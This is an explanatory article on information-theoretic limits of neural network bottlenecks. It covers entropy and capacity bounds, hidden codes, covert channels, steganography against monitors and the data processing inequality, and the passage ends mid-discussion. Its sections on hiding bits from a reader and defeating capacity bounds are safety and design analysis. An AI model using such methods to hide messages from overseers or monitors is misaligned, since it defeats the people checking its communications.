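# How much information a neural network bottleneck can carry, and how trained networks hide more in it

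## What a channel and a bottleneck are in a neural network

A neural network is a program made of adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the program does its task well. Many AI systems consist of several networks, or of one network with distinct parts, that pass messages to one another. A bottleneck is a deliberately small channel between two parts, and the designers intend all information from one to the other to pass through it. Whatever passes through it is called the code, which one part (the sender) writes and the other (the receiver) reads.

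If a bottleneck's code has room for four bits, the receiver can receive at most four bits of information about the sender's input. This limit holds only if the designer counted the room correctly and nothing reaches the receiver by another route, and either condition can fail without anyone noticing.

Suppose a sender sees a 20-digit binary number, such as 1011 0010 1110 0101 1001, but can pass on only the first four digits, here 1011. The receiver can then narrow the 1,048,576 possible numbers to 65,536, but no further.

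### Counting in bits

The bit comes from the work of Claude Shannon, who founded information theory. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) set meaning aside: "These semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." The amount of information depends only on which messages could have been sent and how probable each one was. In a bottleneck, therefore, a bit that no person would notice counts as much as one that anybody can read.

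A bit is the amount of information that rules out half of the probability. Each digit in the toy case halves the candidates, so four digits provide four bits. "Bit" also means a binary digit, a 0 or 1, which can carry less than one bit of information. The tutorial *A Visual Introduction to Information Theory* compares the binary digit to a one-litre bottle, which may hold only half a litre of water.

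Entropy is the average information in an outcome, or equally the average uncertainty before it arrives:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

Shannon's example is a source that produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 have exactly that average length, because the most common letter gets the shortest codeword. If the four letters were equally likely, the entropy would be 2 bits. The toy number has an entropy of 20 bits if all its values are equally likely. If it were zero half the time and equally likely to be any other value the rest of the time, its entropy would be about 11 bits, although it would still be 20 binary digits long.

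Mutual information is the average number of bits by which seeing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an input X and a code Z,

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z)

where H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. In the toy case that is 20 − 16 = 4 bits. Noise makes the sum less obvious. Shannon considered a line that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second and garbles one in a hundred. It is tempting to put the rate at 990 bits per second, but the person at the far end does not know which symbols are wrong, and that ignorance costs 81 bits per second, which leaves 919. If the line garbled half of the symbols, half would still come out right by luck, and the mutual information would be zero. Unlike correlation, which captures only straight-line relationships, mutual information registers every kind of statistical dependence, however odd the encoding.

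Capacity is the largest mutual information that a channel allows between what goes in, S, and what comes out, R, over all ways of using it:

C = max I(S; R), over all distributions p(s)

A teletype with 32 symbols has a capacity of five bits per symbol, even if its operator sends less information than that. Shannon's noisy line has a capacity of 0.919 bits per symbol, which it reaches when 0 and 1 are equally frequent; always sending 0 would convey no information. Shannon also proved that a suitable encoding can make errors as rare as we like at any rate below a noisy channel's capacity, but not at any rate above it. For a noiseless code, the capacity formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states, so a code with 16 states carries at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

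To guarantee a limit on how much information a channel in a neural network can carry, a designer needs to know its capacity or an upper bound on it. Mutual information only measures how much the channel carries as the sender currently uses it, which further training can change.

### Encoders, decoders and the code between them

An encoder is the part of a neural network that turns an input into a code, and a decoder is the part that turns the code into an output. Engineers call the code latent because it is neither the input nor the output. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) formally defines an internal variable Z as a bottleneck between input X and output Y if the three form a chain X → Z → Y, meaning that once Z is fixed, X has no further influence on Y.

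That definition does not require Z to be small. Oomerjee and colleagues prove that a language model (a network that continues a text piece by piece) has a bottleneck of this kind, made up of its final internal state and its cache, the store of intermediate results it keeps about everything read so far. The cache grows with every word, and they show that ordinary training encourages it to retain information about the text. A bottleneck therefore limits information only if everything must pass through it and it is narrow, and a designer has to establish these two properties separately.

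The code can be an image or ordinary English instead of a list of numbers. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, used images. They trained one network to turn aerial photographs into maps and another to turn the maps back into photographs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used English to encode activations, the lists of numbers inside a language model while it processes text. Their encoder describes an activation in words, and their decoder recovers the original activation "from that text alone", according to the AI company Anthropic's own summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders*. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that the encoder is a full copy of the language model, with the activation fed in where a word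 would normally enter.

One reason to build a bottleneck is compression. A network that keeps every detail of its training examples may do badly on new ones, and the information bottleneck method therefore trains Z to minimise

I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

so that Z drops what it can about the input while keeping what helps to predict the output. The number β sets the exchange rate between the two. Oomerjee and colleagues cite a proof that, for independent data, the error on new examples has a bound that grows with the square root of (I(X; Z) + 1)/n, where n is the number of training examples. Their own system adds a small network that rewrites parts of a language model's cache after each line of reasoning, with gains of up to 6.6 percentage points on some mathematics tests. The rewritten entries take up just as much memory as before. What the design aims to reduce is the information in them, so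 the size of a code in memory is a poor guide to what it carries.

Other bottlenecks are designed for people to read. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of human concepts from its input and then predicts the answer from those concepts. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) gives "red" and "dog" as examples, and says a core advantage is that an expert can change the answer by correcting a wrong concept while the model is in use. The English descriptions of activations have a similar purpose. In both cases the reader relies on the legible content, the part of a code that a person can see and interpret as the designer intended. How useful this is depends on whether the receiver relies on the same content.

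A third reason is to limit what information one component can send to another, for instance because the sender handles confidential data or is not fully trusted. The toy case is an example of this.

### How the receiver can learn more than four digits

Suppose the designer of the toy system intends the code to be a single whole number from 0 to 15. That gives 16 states, or four bits, and the sender should transmit 11, which is 1011 in binary. But if the software stores the number with decimals, the sender can transmit 11.18105, and the part after the point is enough to work out the other sixteen binary digits. Steps of 1/65,536 between whole numbers give 16 × 65,536 = 1,048,576 states, which is enough for all 20 bits, so the code can carry more than the designer intended. Designers of real systems can make the same mistake. In the concept models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept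 Bottleneck Models* (2025) analyses, each yes-or-no concept is represented by a continuous number, which a formula converts into a probability between 0 and 1. That number can hold many more bits than a yes-or-no answer, which carries at most one.

Now suppose the code is a few English sentences saying that the number begins with 1011. The designer knows that English has more than sixteen ways to say this, and judges how much the passage carries by reading it instead of counting the possible messages. But if the passage has sixteen places where either of two wordings would do, such as "begins" or "starts", or a comma or none, the sender can use each choice to encode one of the remaining digits. The receiver then gets all twenty bits, while a person reading the passage sees only four. Information that a message carries outside its legible content is called a hidden code. The decimals in 11.18105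 are also a hidden code if the designer's display shows only whole numbers, so a misjudged capacity and a hidden code often occur together.

Even if we count a code's states correctly, we still don't know which information it carries. A code with exactly sixteen states can carry the last four binary digits of the number as easily as the first four. If it was meant to carry the first four, the receiver may still learn no more than four bits, but about the wrong digits. Researchers call it leakage when a code holds information beyond what it should, given its label or purpose.

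Finally, the code may be clean while the extra digits reach the receiver through a bypass, a route that avoids the bottleneck. For example, the sender might answer at once when the fifth digit is 0 and after a pause when it is 1, and the receiver's behaviour might depend on when the answer arrives. Or the design may include a direct connection from the input to the receiver. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) mentions older systems with such a connection, which predict concepts from the input and then use both the concepts and the input to predict the answer. Correcting a concept in these systems has an effect, but nobody can isolate it because of what the paper calls the "side channel" from input to answer. "Side channel" can also mean, more broadly, any hidden code or bypass that the designer's count of bits left out.

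The distinction matters because the hidden digits and the pause need separate fixes. Rounding 11.18105 to 11 removes the digits, and using a fixed response time removes the pause.

### The prisoners' problem and the confinement problem

Both kinds of leak have a history in computer security. Steganography means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking carrier, such as an image or a text. Mathematicians began studying it because of a story that the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons presented in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells have to plan an escape, but they can exchange messages only through the warden's agents, and the warden insists on reading everything.

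Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, describes the smallest possible solution. The prisoners encrypt their messages so that each can tell a genuine one from a forgery, and they give the warden a key that decrypts them all. The warden doesn't know that every message has two encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text. He decrypts the message and finds the text he expected. The receiver decrypts it too, but also checks which form arrived, which gives him one more bit. Simmons grants that the warden would technically be right to say that the message hides nothing, because the extra bit lies in the choice between two equivalent ways of sending it. The sixteen choices of wording in the toy case carry information in the same way.

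Simmons then showed how large such a channel can get. In two digital signature schemes of the time, a signed message was about three times as long as the message alone. One third of the bits carried the message, one third protected against forgery, and one third served no purpose. The hidden channel could use all of the last third, so it could carry as much information as the message itself.

Unlike the prisoners, a neural network can hide information without a plan. Researchers use "hides" to describe where the information sits, without implying intent. Training changes the sender's numbers in whatever direction lowers the loss, which measures the system's errors. If the receiver does better with the other sixteen digits, and nothing in the loss discourages decimals, those digits are likely to end up in the decimals. Chu and colleagues, who put "hides" in quotation marks, similarly attribute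 the hidden detail in their maps to the training loss.

Whether information counts as hidden also depends on the reader. The mutual information between the toy number and the English sentences is 20 bits, whether or not anyone can decode them. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, therefore use usable information, which is how much a message improves the decisions of a given class of readers. Encrypting a text may preserve its Shannon information but make it useless to anyone without the key. On their definition, a message is steganographic if it helps the receiver more than it helps a reader of similar ability who does not know the scheme. The extreme case is a private code, which only the receiver trained with that sender can read.

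Bypasses appeared in the literature ten years before the prisoners' problem. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on confidential data and be sure that the program would not leak the data to its owner. One of the possible leaks he listed was the bill. The program's owner has to receive a copy, so the program can hide data in a message that has a legitimate purpose. A strict format for bills reduces this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits" but does not eliminate it.

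Another leak used the load on the machine. A program that alternates between heavy and light work slows other programs by varying amounts, and one of them can measure the slowdown. This channel is noisy and perhaps very slow, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable encoding will get the data through however small the effect, as long as it is not zero. He called such paths, which were not intended for communication at all, "covert channels"; later writers use the term more broadly. On systems that prevent a file from being open for reading and writing at once, a program could leak data even if it only had permission to read files. Whether a file is open then works as a shared switch, and with three files, one for data and two for timing, the program can send a stream of bits.

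Lampson proposed letting the customer specify in advance everything that goes into these channels, including the bill, and having the operating system enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating unneeded disk traffic. This requires a complete list of the channels, and he doubted that a rigorous way to find them all would exist for a system of even moderate complexity. Enforcement could also use a lot of computing resources. For customers who can accept some leakage, he suggested bounding the capacity of the covert channels, which would use fewer.

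## Three ways to bound the bits in a code

Lampson's advice to bound a channel's capacity doesn't include a method for calculating the bound. For a bottleneck in a neural network, a designer can count the states the code can take, compare the strength of the signal with the noise on it, or measure how far the encoder's output differs from a fixed distribution. Each method gives an upper bound on I(X; Z), the information that the code Z holds about the input X. If the code is the receiver's only source of information about X, the bound also applies to anything the receiver infers from the code.

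### Counting states

The toy case already relied on this bound, log₂ N bits for a code with N states. To derive it, write I(X; Z) as H(Z) − H(Z | X). The second term cannot be negative, and H(Z) is largest when all N states are equally likely, so

I(X; Z) ≤ H(Z) ≤ log₂ N

The argument uses no fact about the encoder, its training or its inputs, so no amount of training can get round it.

Many image models have a code of this kind. They replace each vector the encoder produces with the nearest entry in a codebook, which is a list of stored vectors. Suppose the codebook has 1,024 entries and the encoder fills a 32 by 32 grid with them. Each choice carries at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, so the grid's 1,024 positions carry at most 10,240 bits, or 1,280 bytes. The length of the entries doesn't change this limit. If each entry were a list of 256 numbers, the grid would contain 262,144 numbers but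 could still take only 2^10,240 states. The limit holds because the receiver gets only the codebook entries, never the encoder's raw output.

The common float32 format stores each number in 32 binary digits. By this count, a code of four such numbers can carry up to 4 × 32 = 128 bits, slightly less in practice because some patterns of digits don't represent ordinary numbers. That is enough for six of the 20-digit numbers in the toy case. Calling the code "four-dimensional" doesn't limit its bits, because the term describes how many numbers the code has and leaves open how finely the receiver can tell their values apart. If the system rounded each number to one of 16 levels, the limit would be 16 bits.

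Some published capacity measures do not cap the information in a message. *How Wide and How Deep?* (You, Zheng and Cartlidge, 2025), for example, estimates how wide and deep a graph neural network should be by treating the entries of a matrix as samples of a single random variable. By this definition, a matrix of four numbers has an entropy of at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Those 2 bits describe how varied the four entries are, while the 128 bits reflect how many different matrices the sender could transmit. The paper presents its measure as a tractable stand-in for the full information content, and it may well be useful for choosing layer widths.

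### Signal power against noise

A designer who does not want to round the numbers can add noise instead, which makes fine differences useless to the receiver. Suppose the encoder writes d numbers, S, and the system adds independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of variance σ² to each, so that the receiver gets Z = S + noise. Let P be the signal's power, the average square of the encoder's numbers. Then

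I(X; Z) ≤ I(S; Z) ≤ (d/2) log₂(1 + P/σ²)

The first step holds because Z depends on the input only through S. The second uses differential entropy h, the counterpart of entropy for continuous numbers. Differences in h still measure information, so I(S; Z) = h(Z) − h(Z | S). Given S, the only uncertainty left is the noise, which contributes ½ log₂(2πeσ²) per dimension. Without S, each received number has a variance of at most P + σ². Its differential entropy is therefore at most ½ log₂(2πe(P + σ²)), the value for a Gaussian, which has the largest differential entropy of any distribution with a given variance. Subtracting the noise term leaves at most ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²) per dimension. Spreading the power unevenly over the dimensions lowers the total.

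With d = 4 and P = σ² = 1, the bound is (4/2) log₂ 2 = 2 bits. Without noise, the same four numbers could carry up to 128 bits.

In *GRIP*, Teng (2026) built almost exactly this bottleneck into a language model that answers questions using retrieved documents. Such models tend to neglect the documents and answer from the question and their own stored knowledge. In Teng's design the question reaches the model at full width, while a short extract from the documents passes through four numbers with noise of variance 1. This channel is meant to be too narrow to repeat the question. Teng puts its capacity at "approximately 2–4 bits" for each reasoning step, taking P to be about 1 "after normalisation". With P = 1 in every dimension, the formula gives 2 bits, the bottom of that range, and 4 bits would require P = 3. If 1 were instead the total power across all four numbers, the capacity would be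 about 0.64 bits.

The larger difficulty is that P may not stay at 1. Teng's equation for the bottleneck has no normalising step. The last operation before the noise is multiplication by a learned matrix, whose entries can grow during training. A mild penalty on large weights discourages this growth but sets no limit. For d = 4 and σ² = 1, the bound changes with the scale of the encoder's output as follows.

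| Scale of output | P | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 bits |
| 2 | 4 | 4.6 bits |
| 10 | 100 | 13.3 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 39.9 bits |

Once the signal is well above the noise, each doubling of scale adds about one bit per dimension. A stronger signal is easier for the receiver to read, so training favors raising P unless something limits it. If the network also sets its own noise level, it can get the same effect by making σ smaller. Rescaling every code to a fixed length before adding noise of a fixed size prevents both. The bound holds if the GRIP software does this. Otherwise, the figure of 2 to 4 bits only describes a network whose P happens to be between 1 and 3.

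Limiting the average power is weaker than limiting the power of every code. A sender could write zeros for 999 inputs out of every thousand and use a power of 1,000 in each dimension for the other one. The average power per dimension would still be 1, but codes for the rare inputs could carry almost 20 bits.

Teng also tested width and noise separately on HotpotQA, whose questions each need facts from more than one document, and estimated how much information the code carried about the question. With four noisy dimensions, the estimate was 0.47 bits. Removing the noise raised it to 2.38 bits. Keeping the noise but widening the code to 4,096 dimensions raised it to 10.85 bits, where the formula would allow 2,048 bits at P = σ². Teng warns that the estimator is biased and relies only on comparisons between its results. The estimates also cannot confirm the 2 to 4 bits, because they measure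 information about the question, while the capacity bound applies to information about the document extract. They are consistent with the formula's implication that noise restricts a code little if the code is wide enough.

Even a correct bound on this code would not limit what the model learns from the documents, because the system also adds the extract to the model's context as ordinary text after each reasoning step. Teng describes this second route as deliberate, and removing it lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 8.2 percentage points.

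### When a code has both limits

If a code has finitely many states and also passes through noise, both bounds apply and the smaller one is the limit. Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026) analyse such a code in *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*. A holographic reduced representation stores several items in a single long vector. The network combines each of m fixed random label vectors with a value vector and adds up the results. To read one value back, it applies an approximate inverse of that value's label to the sum. The other values in the sum appear as noise, known as crosstalk. The network then replaces each retrieved value with the nearest of k codebook entries and rebuilds the sum from those entries for the decoder.

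The crosstalk, together with the error of the approximate inverse, has about m times the power of the value being read. If it behaves like Gaussian noise, each value passes through d noisy dimensions with P/σ² = 1/m. The codebook limits each value to log₂ k bits. Over all m values,

I(X; Z) ≤ min( m (d/2) log₂(1 + 1/m), m log₂ k )

The experiments used vectors of length 512, nine labels and a codebook of 512 entries. The crosstalk bound is about 350 bits and the codebook bound is 9 × log₂ 512 = 81 bits, so the tighter limit is 81 bits. The vector that reaches the decoder takes up 16,384 bits of memory in float32, but it can take at most 2^81 different values.

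The 81-bit bound is more reliable than the 350-bit bound because it follows from counting alone. The 350-bit bound treats the crosstalk as Gaussian noise and the labels as random, although the labels are fixed once the network is set up. It also neglects a term for the dependence between values. These approximations do no harm here, because the codebook would need at least about 500 billion entries for the crosstalk bound to become the tighter of the two. Adding labels would not raise the crosstalk bound much, because each new value adds to the noise on the others. The bound stays below about 369 bits for any number of labels.

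This design also lacks the loophole of the previous one. Velasquez Olivera and colleagues show that scaling up all the vectors scales up the crosstalk too, so the signal-to-noise ratio remains 1/m.

### Charging for information

A third approach penalizes information in the code during training. It is standard in variational autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a code and rebuild the input from it. For each input x, the encoder outputs a probability distribution q(z | x), usually a Gaussian with its own mean and variance, and the system draws the code from that distribution. The loss penalizes the distance between q(z | x) and a prior r(z), a distribution that is the same for every input. The usual prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in each dimension.

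The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(q ‖ r), the average of log₂(q/r) over codes drawn from q. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. To see why it bounds information, let q(z) be the distribution of codes over all inputs together, and split the logarithm in two:

log₂[q(z | x)/r(z)] = log₂[q(z | x)/q(z)] + log₂[q(z)/r(z)]

Averaged over inputs and codes, the first term on the right is exactly the mutual information, and the second is another KL divergence, which cannot be negative:

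average of D(q(z | x) ‖ r) = I(X; Z) + D(q(z) ‖ r) ≥ I(X; Z)

The inequality holds for any fixed prior, and it is tightest when the prior matches the overall distribution of codes. The variational information bottleneck uses it to make the information bottleneck method practical: it replaces I(X; Z), which is hard to compute, with the average KL divergence, which has a simple formula when both distributions are Gaussian. For a mean μ and variance s², and the usual prior, each dimension costs

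½ (μ² + s² − ln s² − 1) nats

A nat is the unit that results from using natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.

For the earlier four-number code with P = σ² = 1, the average KL divergence is 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, compared with 2 bits from the Gaussian bound. If the means themselves follow a Gaussian, the code carries 2 bits, and the other 0.9 comes from the mismatch between the codes, whose overall variance is 2, and the prior, whose variance is 1. If the encoder makes its output ten times larger, the KL divergence rises to 200 nats, or about 289 bits. Shrinking the noise also raises the KL divergence, through the term −ln s². The loss therefore penalises both ways of defeating a Gaussian bound that has no enforced limits on signal power and noise, but it does not prevent them.

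A penalty on the KL divergence, unlike a cap, sets no fixed limit on it. If the penalty has weight β, training will add another nat whenever that lowers the rest of the loss by more than β. The designer therefore cannot tell from β alone how many bits get through, and has to measure the KL divergence after training.

The result is an average over inputs. Suppose the codes for 999 of every 1,000 inputs match the prior exactly and carry no information, while the codes for the rest each have a KL divergence of 1,000 bits from the prior. The average is 1 bit, but if the rare inputs are the confidential ones, their codes may carry nearly 1,000 bits about each of them. The average also depends on the inputs, and can be much higher on inputs unlike the training data. A counting bound holds for any mix of inputs, including the rare ones on their own.

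### A 32-number code with little more than one bit

*TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) applies the KL bound to a system that removes gender or ethnicity from the vectors used in face recognition. During training, the system encodes each face vector twice. One code is meant to preserve identity, and the other, the class latent, is meant to take up the attribute being removed. A decoder rebuilds the face vector from both. The class latent has 32 dimensions, which leave plenty of room for identity as well, so it matters how much information it actually holds.

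Its prior is not the same for every input. It is a Gaussian centred on a different learned point for each label, such as male or female. To apply the bound, Öztürk and colleagues replace these priors with their average over the labels. At every point, this average is at least 1/|C| times any one of the originals, where |C| is the number of labels, so the replacement adds at most log |C| to the KL divergence:

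I(X; Z) ≤ average KL divergence + log |C|

The measured divergence was 0.03 nats for gender, which has two labels, and at most 0.11 nats for ethnicity, which has four. This gives bounds of 0.72 and 1.50 nats, or about 1.04 and 2.16 bits, so on the training data the 32 numbers can hold barely more information than the label itself. The same bounds limit how much information the class latent can add to what the decoder gets from the identity code.

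The bound covers only codes drawn at random from the encoder's distribution, so it doesn't apply to the many systems that drop the randomness after training and use the mean. In one variant of the ethnicity model, the divergence rounded to 0.000 nats and the priors for the four labels were nearly identical, so a randomly drawn code carried almost no information. Yet classifiers given the noise-free mean identified ethnicity with 86.9% balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 25%. A divergence that rounds to 0.000 still allows the mean to move by about 0.03 from the centre of the prior. Noise in 32 dimensions has a typical size of 5.7, which hides such a small movement, but without the noise a classifier can magnify it. The only hard limit on the mean is the count of bits used to store it, which is 1,024 for 32 float32 numbers.

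In another variant, training exploited scale by shrinking the signal, the opposite of the change that threatens GRIP. The loss rewarded the encoder for making gender unpredictable from the noisy identity code. When this reward had a high weight, the encoder's means had a typical spread of 0.030 against noise of 0.135, and the classifier trained alongside the encoder did no better than chance. A separate classifier still identified gender from the noise-free code with 70.4% balanced accuracy, because shrinking the signal lowers the Gaussian bound on the noisy code without removing information from the noise-free code.

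### Repeated use and actual use

These limits apply to a single code, and they add up over a sequence of codes. A sequence of n codes with N states each has Nⁿ possible states, so it carries up to n log₂ N bits. The four-bit channel in the toy case can carry the whole 20-digit number in five messages. The 32 by 32 grid, sent for each of the 240 frames in a ten-second video, could carry about 2.5 million bits. GRIP uses its bottleneck twice per question, which doubles Teng's range to 4 to 8 bits.

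The Gaussian and KL bounds add in the same way if the noise is fresh each time. But a receiver that gets several codes for the same input can average out fresh noise. With the four-number code at P = σ² = 1, a hundred noisy copies of one signal can convey up to 13.3 bits, compared with up to 2 bits for a single copy and up to 200 for a hundred different signals. Likewise, with a KL divergence of 0.0005 nats per draw, the bound reaches 5 nats over 10,000 draws for the same input, more than enough to identify one of four groups. A per-message limit therefore bounds the total only if the number of messages is also limited.

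A code often carries much less than its bound. If the encoder used only 64 of the 1,024 codebook entries, each position in the grid would carry at most 6 bits and the whole grid at most 6,144. Researchers often report codebook use as perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the entropy in bits. If the 64 entries occur equally often, the perplexity is 64. Velasquez Olivera and colleagues tracked perplexity during training and found that their network used more of its codebook on the harder image collections. Perplexity for single entries can still overstate how much the whole grid carries, because neighbouring positions may largely repeat one another.

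The receiver's dependence on a code is a separate quantity. When Teng replaced GRIP's four numbers with a code drawn at random from those the system normally produces, accuracy on HotpotQA fell by 35.3 percentage points. The model evidently relies on those few bits, but the drop does not show how many of them it uses.

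## The data processing inequality and the premises it needs

The bounds so far limit what a code holds. To turn them into limits on the receiver, a designer needs the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a message cannot add information about its source. Suppose that X → Z → Y, so that the input X can influence Y only through the code Z. Here Y can be the receiver's output, its internal state, or anything that later systems compute from them. Then

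I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)

The proof uses conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z), which is what Y adds about X for someone who already has Z. By the chain rule, the information in a pair is the information in one member plus whatever the other adds, and the order makes no difference. For the pair (Z, Y) this gives

I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y)

The second term on the left is zero, because X has no further influence on Y once Z is fixed. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so dropping it leaves the inequality. Tulsiani (2025) gives essentially this proof in *Information and Coding Theory*. The dropped term is the information the receiver loses, and it can be zero. For example, the number of heads in a series of coin tosses is as informative about the coin's bias as the full series.

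The inequality implies that if Z carries at most b bits about X, then so does everything downstream, however capable the receiver is and however long it computes. This matters for safety because a designer can limit what an untrusted receiver learns about X without inspecting the receiver.

The data processing inequality says only that processing data cannot increase the information it holds about its source. Oomerjee and colleagues cite it as a reason why rewriting a language model's cache reduces the cache's information about the text, but a reversible rewrite would leave that information unchanged.

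### From bits to guesses

When X is a secret, the practical worry is usually that the receiver will guess it. A message with 2^b possible states multiplies the best chance of guessing X by at most 2^b. To see why, suppose a receiver gets no message and makes one up by picking one of the 2^b states at random. With probability 1/2^b it picks the message the sender would have sent, and then it does as well as a receiver with the real one. Its chance of success is therefore at least 1/2^b of the chance with the message.

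In the toy case, a receiver without the message guesses the 20-digit binary number with probability 1/1,048,576. The four-bit message raises this to 1/65,536 at most. If the receiver can check its guesses and try 1,000 of them, the message can raise its chance of success from about 0.1% to about 1.5%. With 65,536 tries, the message can raise it from 6.25% to 100%.

Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, generalise this bound. Their "maximal leakage" is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing Z can multiply the chance of guessing any function of X, and it has a simple formula:

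L(X → Z) = log₂ Σ_z max_x p(z | x)

No probability exceeds 1, so a code with N states leaks at most log₂ N bits. The formula stays the same if the reader gets several guesses, needs only an approximate answer, or values some answers more than others. It depends only on which inputs are possible, not on how likely they are, so the designer doesn't need to know what the reader expects.

The bound helps only if the secret is hard to guess in the first place. If its most likely value has a probability of 1/10, multiplying by 16 gives a bound of 1.6, which is useless because a probability can never exceed 1.

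### How each premise can fail

The safety argument assumes that there is no bypass. If a receiver gets a constant code and also a direct copy of X, the code carries zero bits, but the receiver has all the information in X. If B is everything that reaches the receiver by other routes, the correct limit on its information about X is I(X; Z) + I(X; B | Z). One can easily leave part of the bottleneck out of Z, for example by counting only a language model's final internal state and forgetting its cache.

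Another premise is that sender and receiver share no context that affects the code. Let X be one secret bit and K a random bit that both of them know, and let the sender transmit Z = 0 if X equals K and Z = 1 otherwise. On its own Z is a coin toss, so I(X; Z) = 0, but the receiver can combine it with K and recover X exactly. Tulsiani uses the same three variables to show that conditioning can raise mutual information, in this case from 0 to 1 bit. In a neural network, K might be a random seed, an earlier exchange or a document that both parts have read. The theorem still holds if every term is conditional on K:

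I(X; Y | K) ≤ I(X; Z | K)

A measurement of I(X; Z) that ignores K can therefore be zero even when the code reveals all of X to a receiver that has K. Counting the N states avoids this problem, because I(X; Z | K) is also at most log₂ N. The guessing bound also still holds, since a receiver that makes up a message can still use K.

The receiver may also know something about X already. If it has sixteen of the twenty digits, a four-bit code can supply the rest. The bounds limit only what the code adds, so the receiver's total knowledge can be much greater. Issa and colleagues prove that their unconditional measure still bounds what the code adds when the code and the receiver's prior knowledge each depend on X separately, with no shared randomness. In that case, a designer can use the bound without finding out what the receiver knows.

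The bound must also be based on the values the system actually transmits. Suppose a log records 11 while the receiver reads 11.18105. Rounding is a form of processing, so by the theorem the rounded copy holds no more information than the original. An estimate from the log is therefore a lower limit on the information the receiver gets, but the designer needs an upper limit.

The effects of repeated channel uses on guessing multiply, so five four-bit messages can raise the chance of a correct guess by a factor of up to 16⁵. If the sender may also choose to transmit nothing, a four-bit code has 17 states rather than 16. Issa and colleagues include this extra state when they analyse software that disguises the timing of a typist's keystrokes by releasing data packets in batches of at most m. Each batch leaks log(m + 1) because it can contain any number of packets from 0 to m.

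Finally, mutual information is an average, so it may not show how often a reader can recover the whole number. A code that passes on all twenty digits one time in five, at random, and is otherwise blank carries 4 bits on average, the same as a code that always gives the first four digits. But a reader of the first code gets the whole number right at least 20% of the time, compared with one time in 65,536 for the second. The average alone therefore cannot guarantee a success rate below 20%, and Fano's inequality, which converts mutual information into a minimum error rate, guarantees only that it is at most about 24% in this case.

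Mutual information can even rank a code that makes a secret easier to guess below one that makes it harder. Issa and colleagues cite an example with an 80-bit secret. The first code transmits the whole secret if it is divisible by eight and otherwise sends a 1. The second always transmits the first eleven bits. The mutual information is about 10.2 bits for the first code and 11 bits for the second, but the chance of guessing the secret is at least 1/8 with the first and at least 1/2⁶⁹ with the second. Maximal leakage ranks them correctly, at about 77 bits for the first and 11 bits for the second.

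For the noise bound, maximal leakage is infinite if both the signal and the noise are Gaussian, because a Gaussian signal is occasionally large enough to stand out from any noise. It is finite if the encoder's numbers must lie between −A and A, and the formula then gives log₂(1 + 2A/(σ√(2π))) bits per dimension. For four numbers with A = σ = 1 that is about 3.4 bits, so the code can improve the chance of a correct guess by a factor of at most about 10. The average-power bound for the same code was 2 bits.

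### A few bits can be decisive

Even if every premise holds, the theorem does not restrict which bits pass. One bit can reveal whether a patient has a disease or whether a password is correct. For a yes-or-no question with even odds, the guessing bound is 16 × ½ = 8, which sets no limit because a probability cannot exceed 1. A four-bit code can settle four such questions with certainty. A designer therefore has to go beyond counting bits and consider the most damaging thing that sixteen messages could convey.

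### Mutual information in deterministic networks

The theorem can also be true but useless, because I(X; Z) may be infinite or may never change. Most trained networks are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same code. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain that if the inputs to such a network vary continuously and the arithmetic is exact, the code can record them in arbitrarily fine variations, and the mutual information is infinite.

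With a finite dataset, the mutual information between the input and a layer is constant instead. Many networks use an activation function such as tanh, an S-shaped curve that each neuron applies to its weighted input. This curve never gives two different inputs the same output. For almost any weights, then, every item in the dataset has its own code in every layer, even if two codes differ only in a distant decimal place. The code identifies the item, so the mutual information is the logarithm of the number of items, both before and after training. Narrower layers don't change this. Real computers have finite precision, but even two float32 numbers can represent up to 2⁶⁴ states, far more than any dataset has items.

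This point was central to a dispute about how networks learn. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small tanh networks, whose layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2, to give yes-or-no labels to 4,096 12-bit patterns. To estimate the information in each layer, they divided every neuron's range into 30 bins and treated values in the same bin as equal. They then plotted each layer's information about the input against its information about the label, on a diagram called the information plane. Early in training, the layers gained information about the label. In a second, much longer phase, they lost information about the input, and Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that this compression largely explained why deep networks do not overfit.

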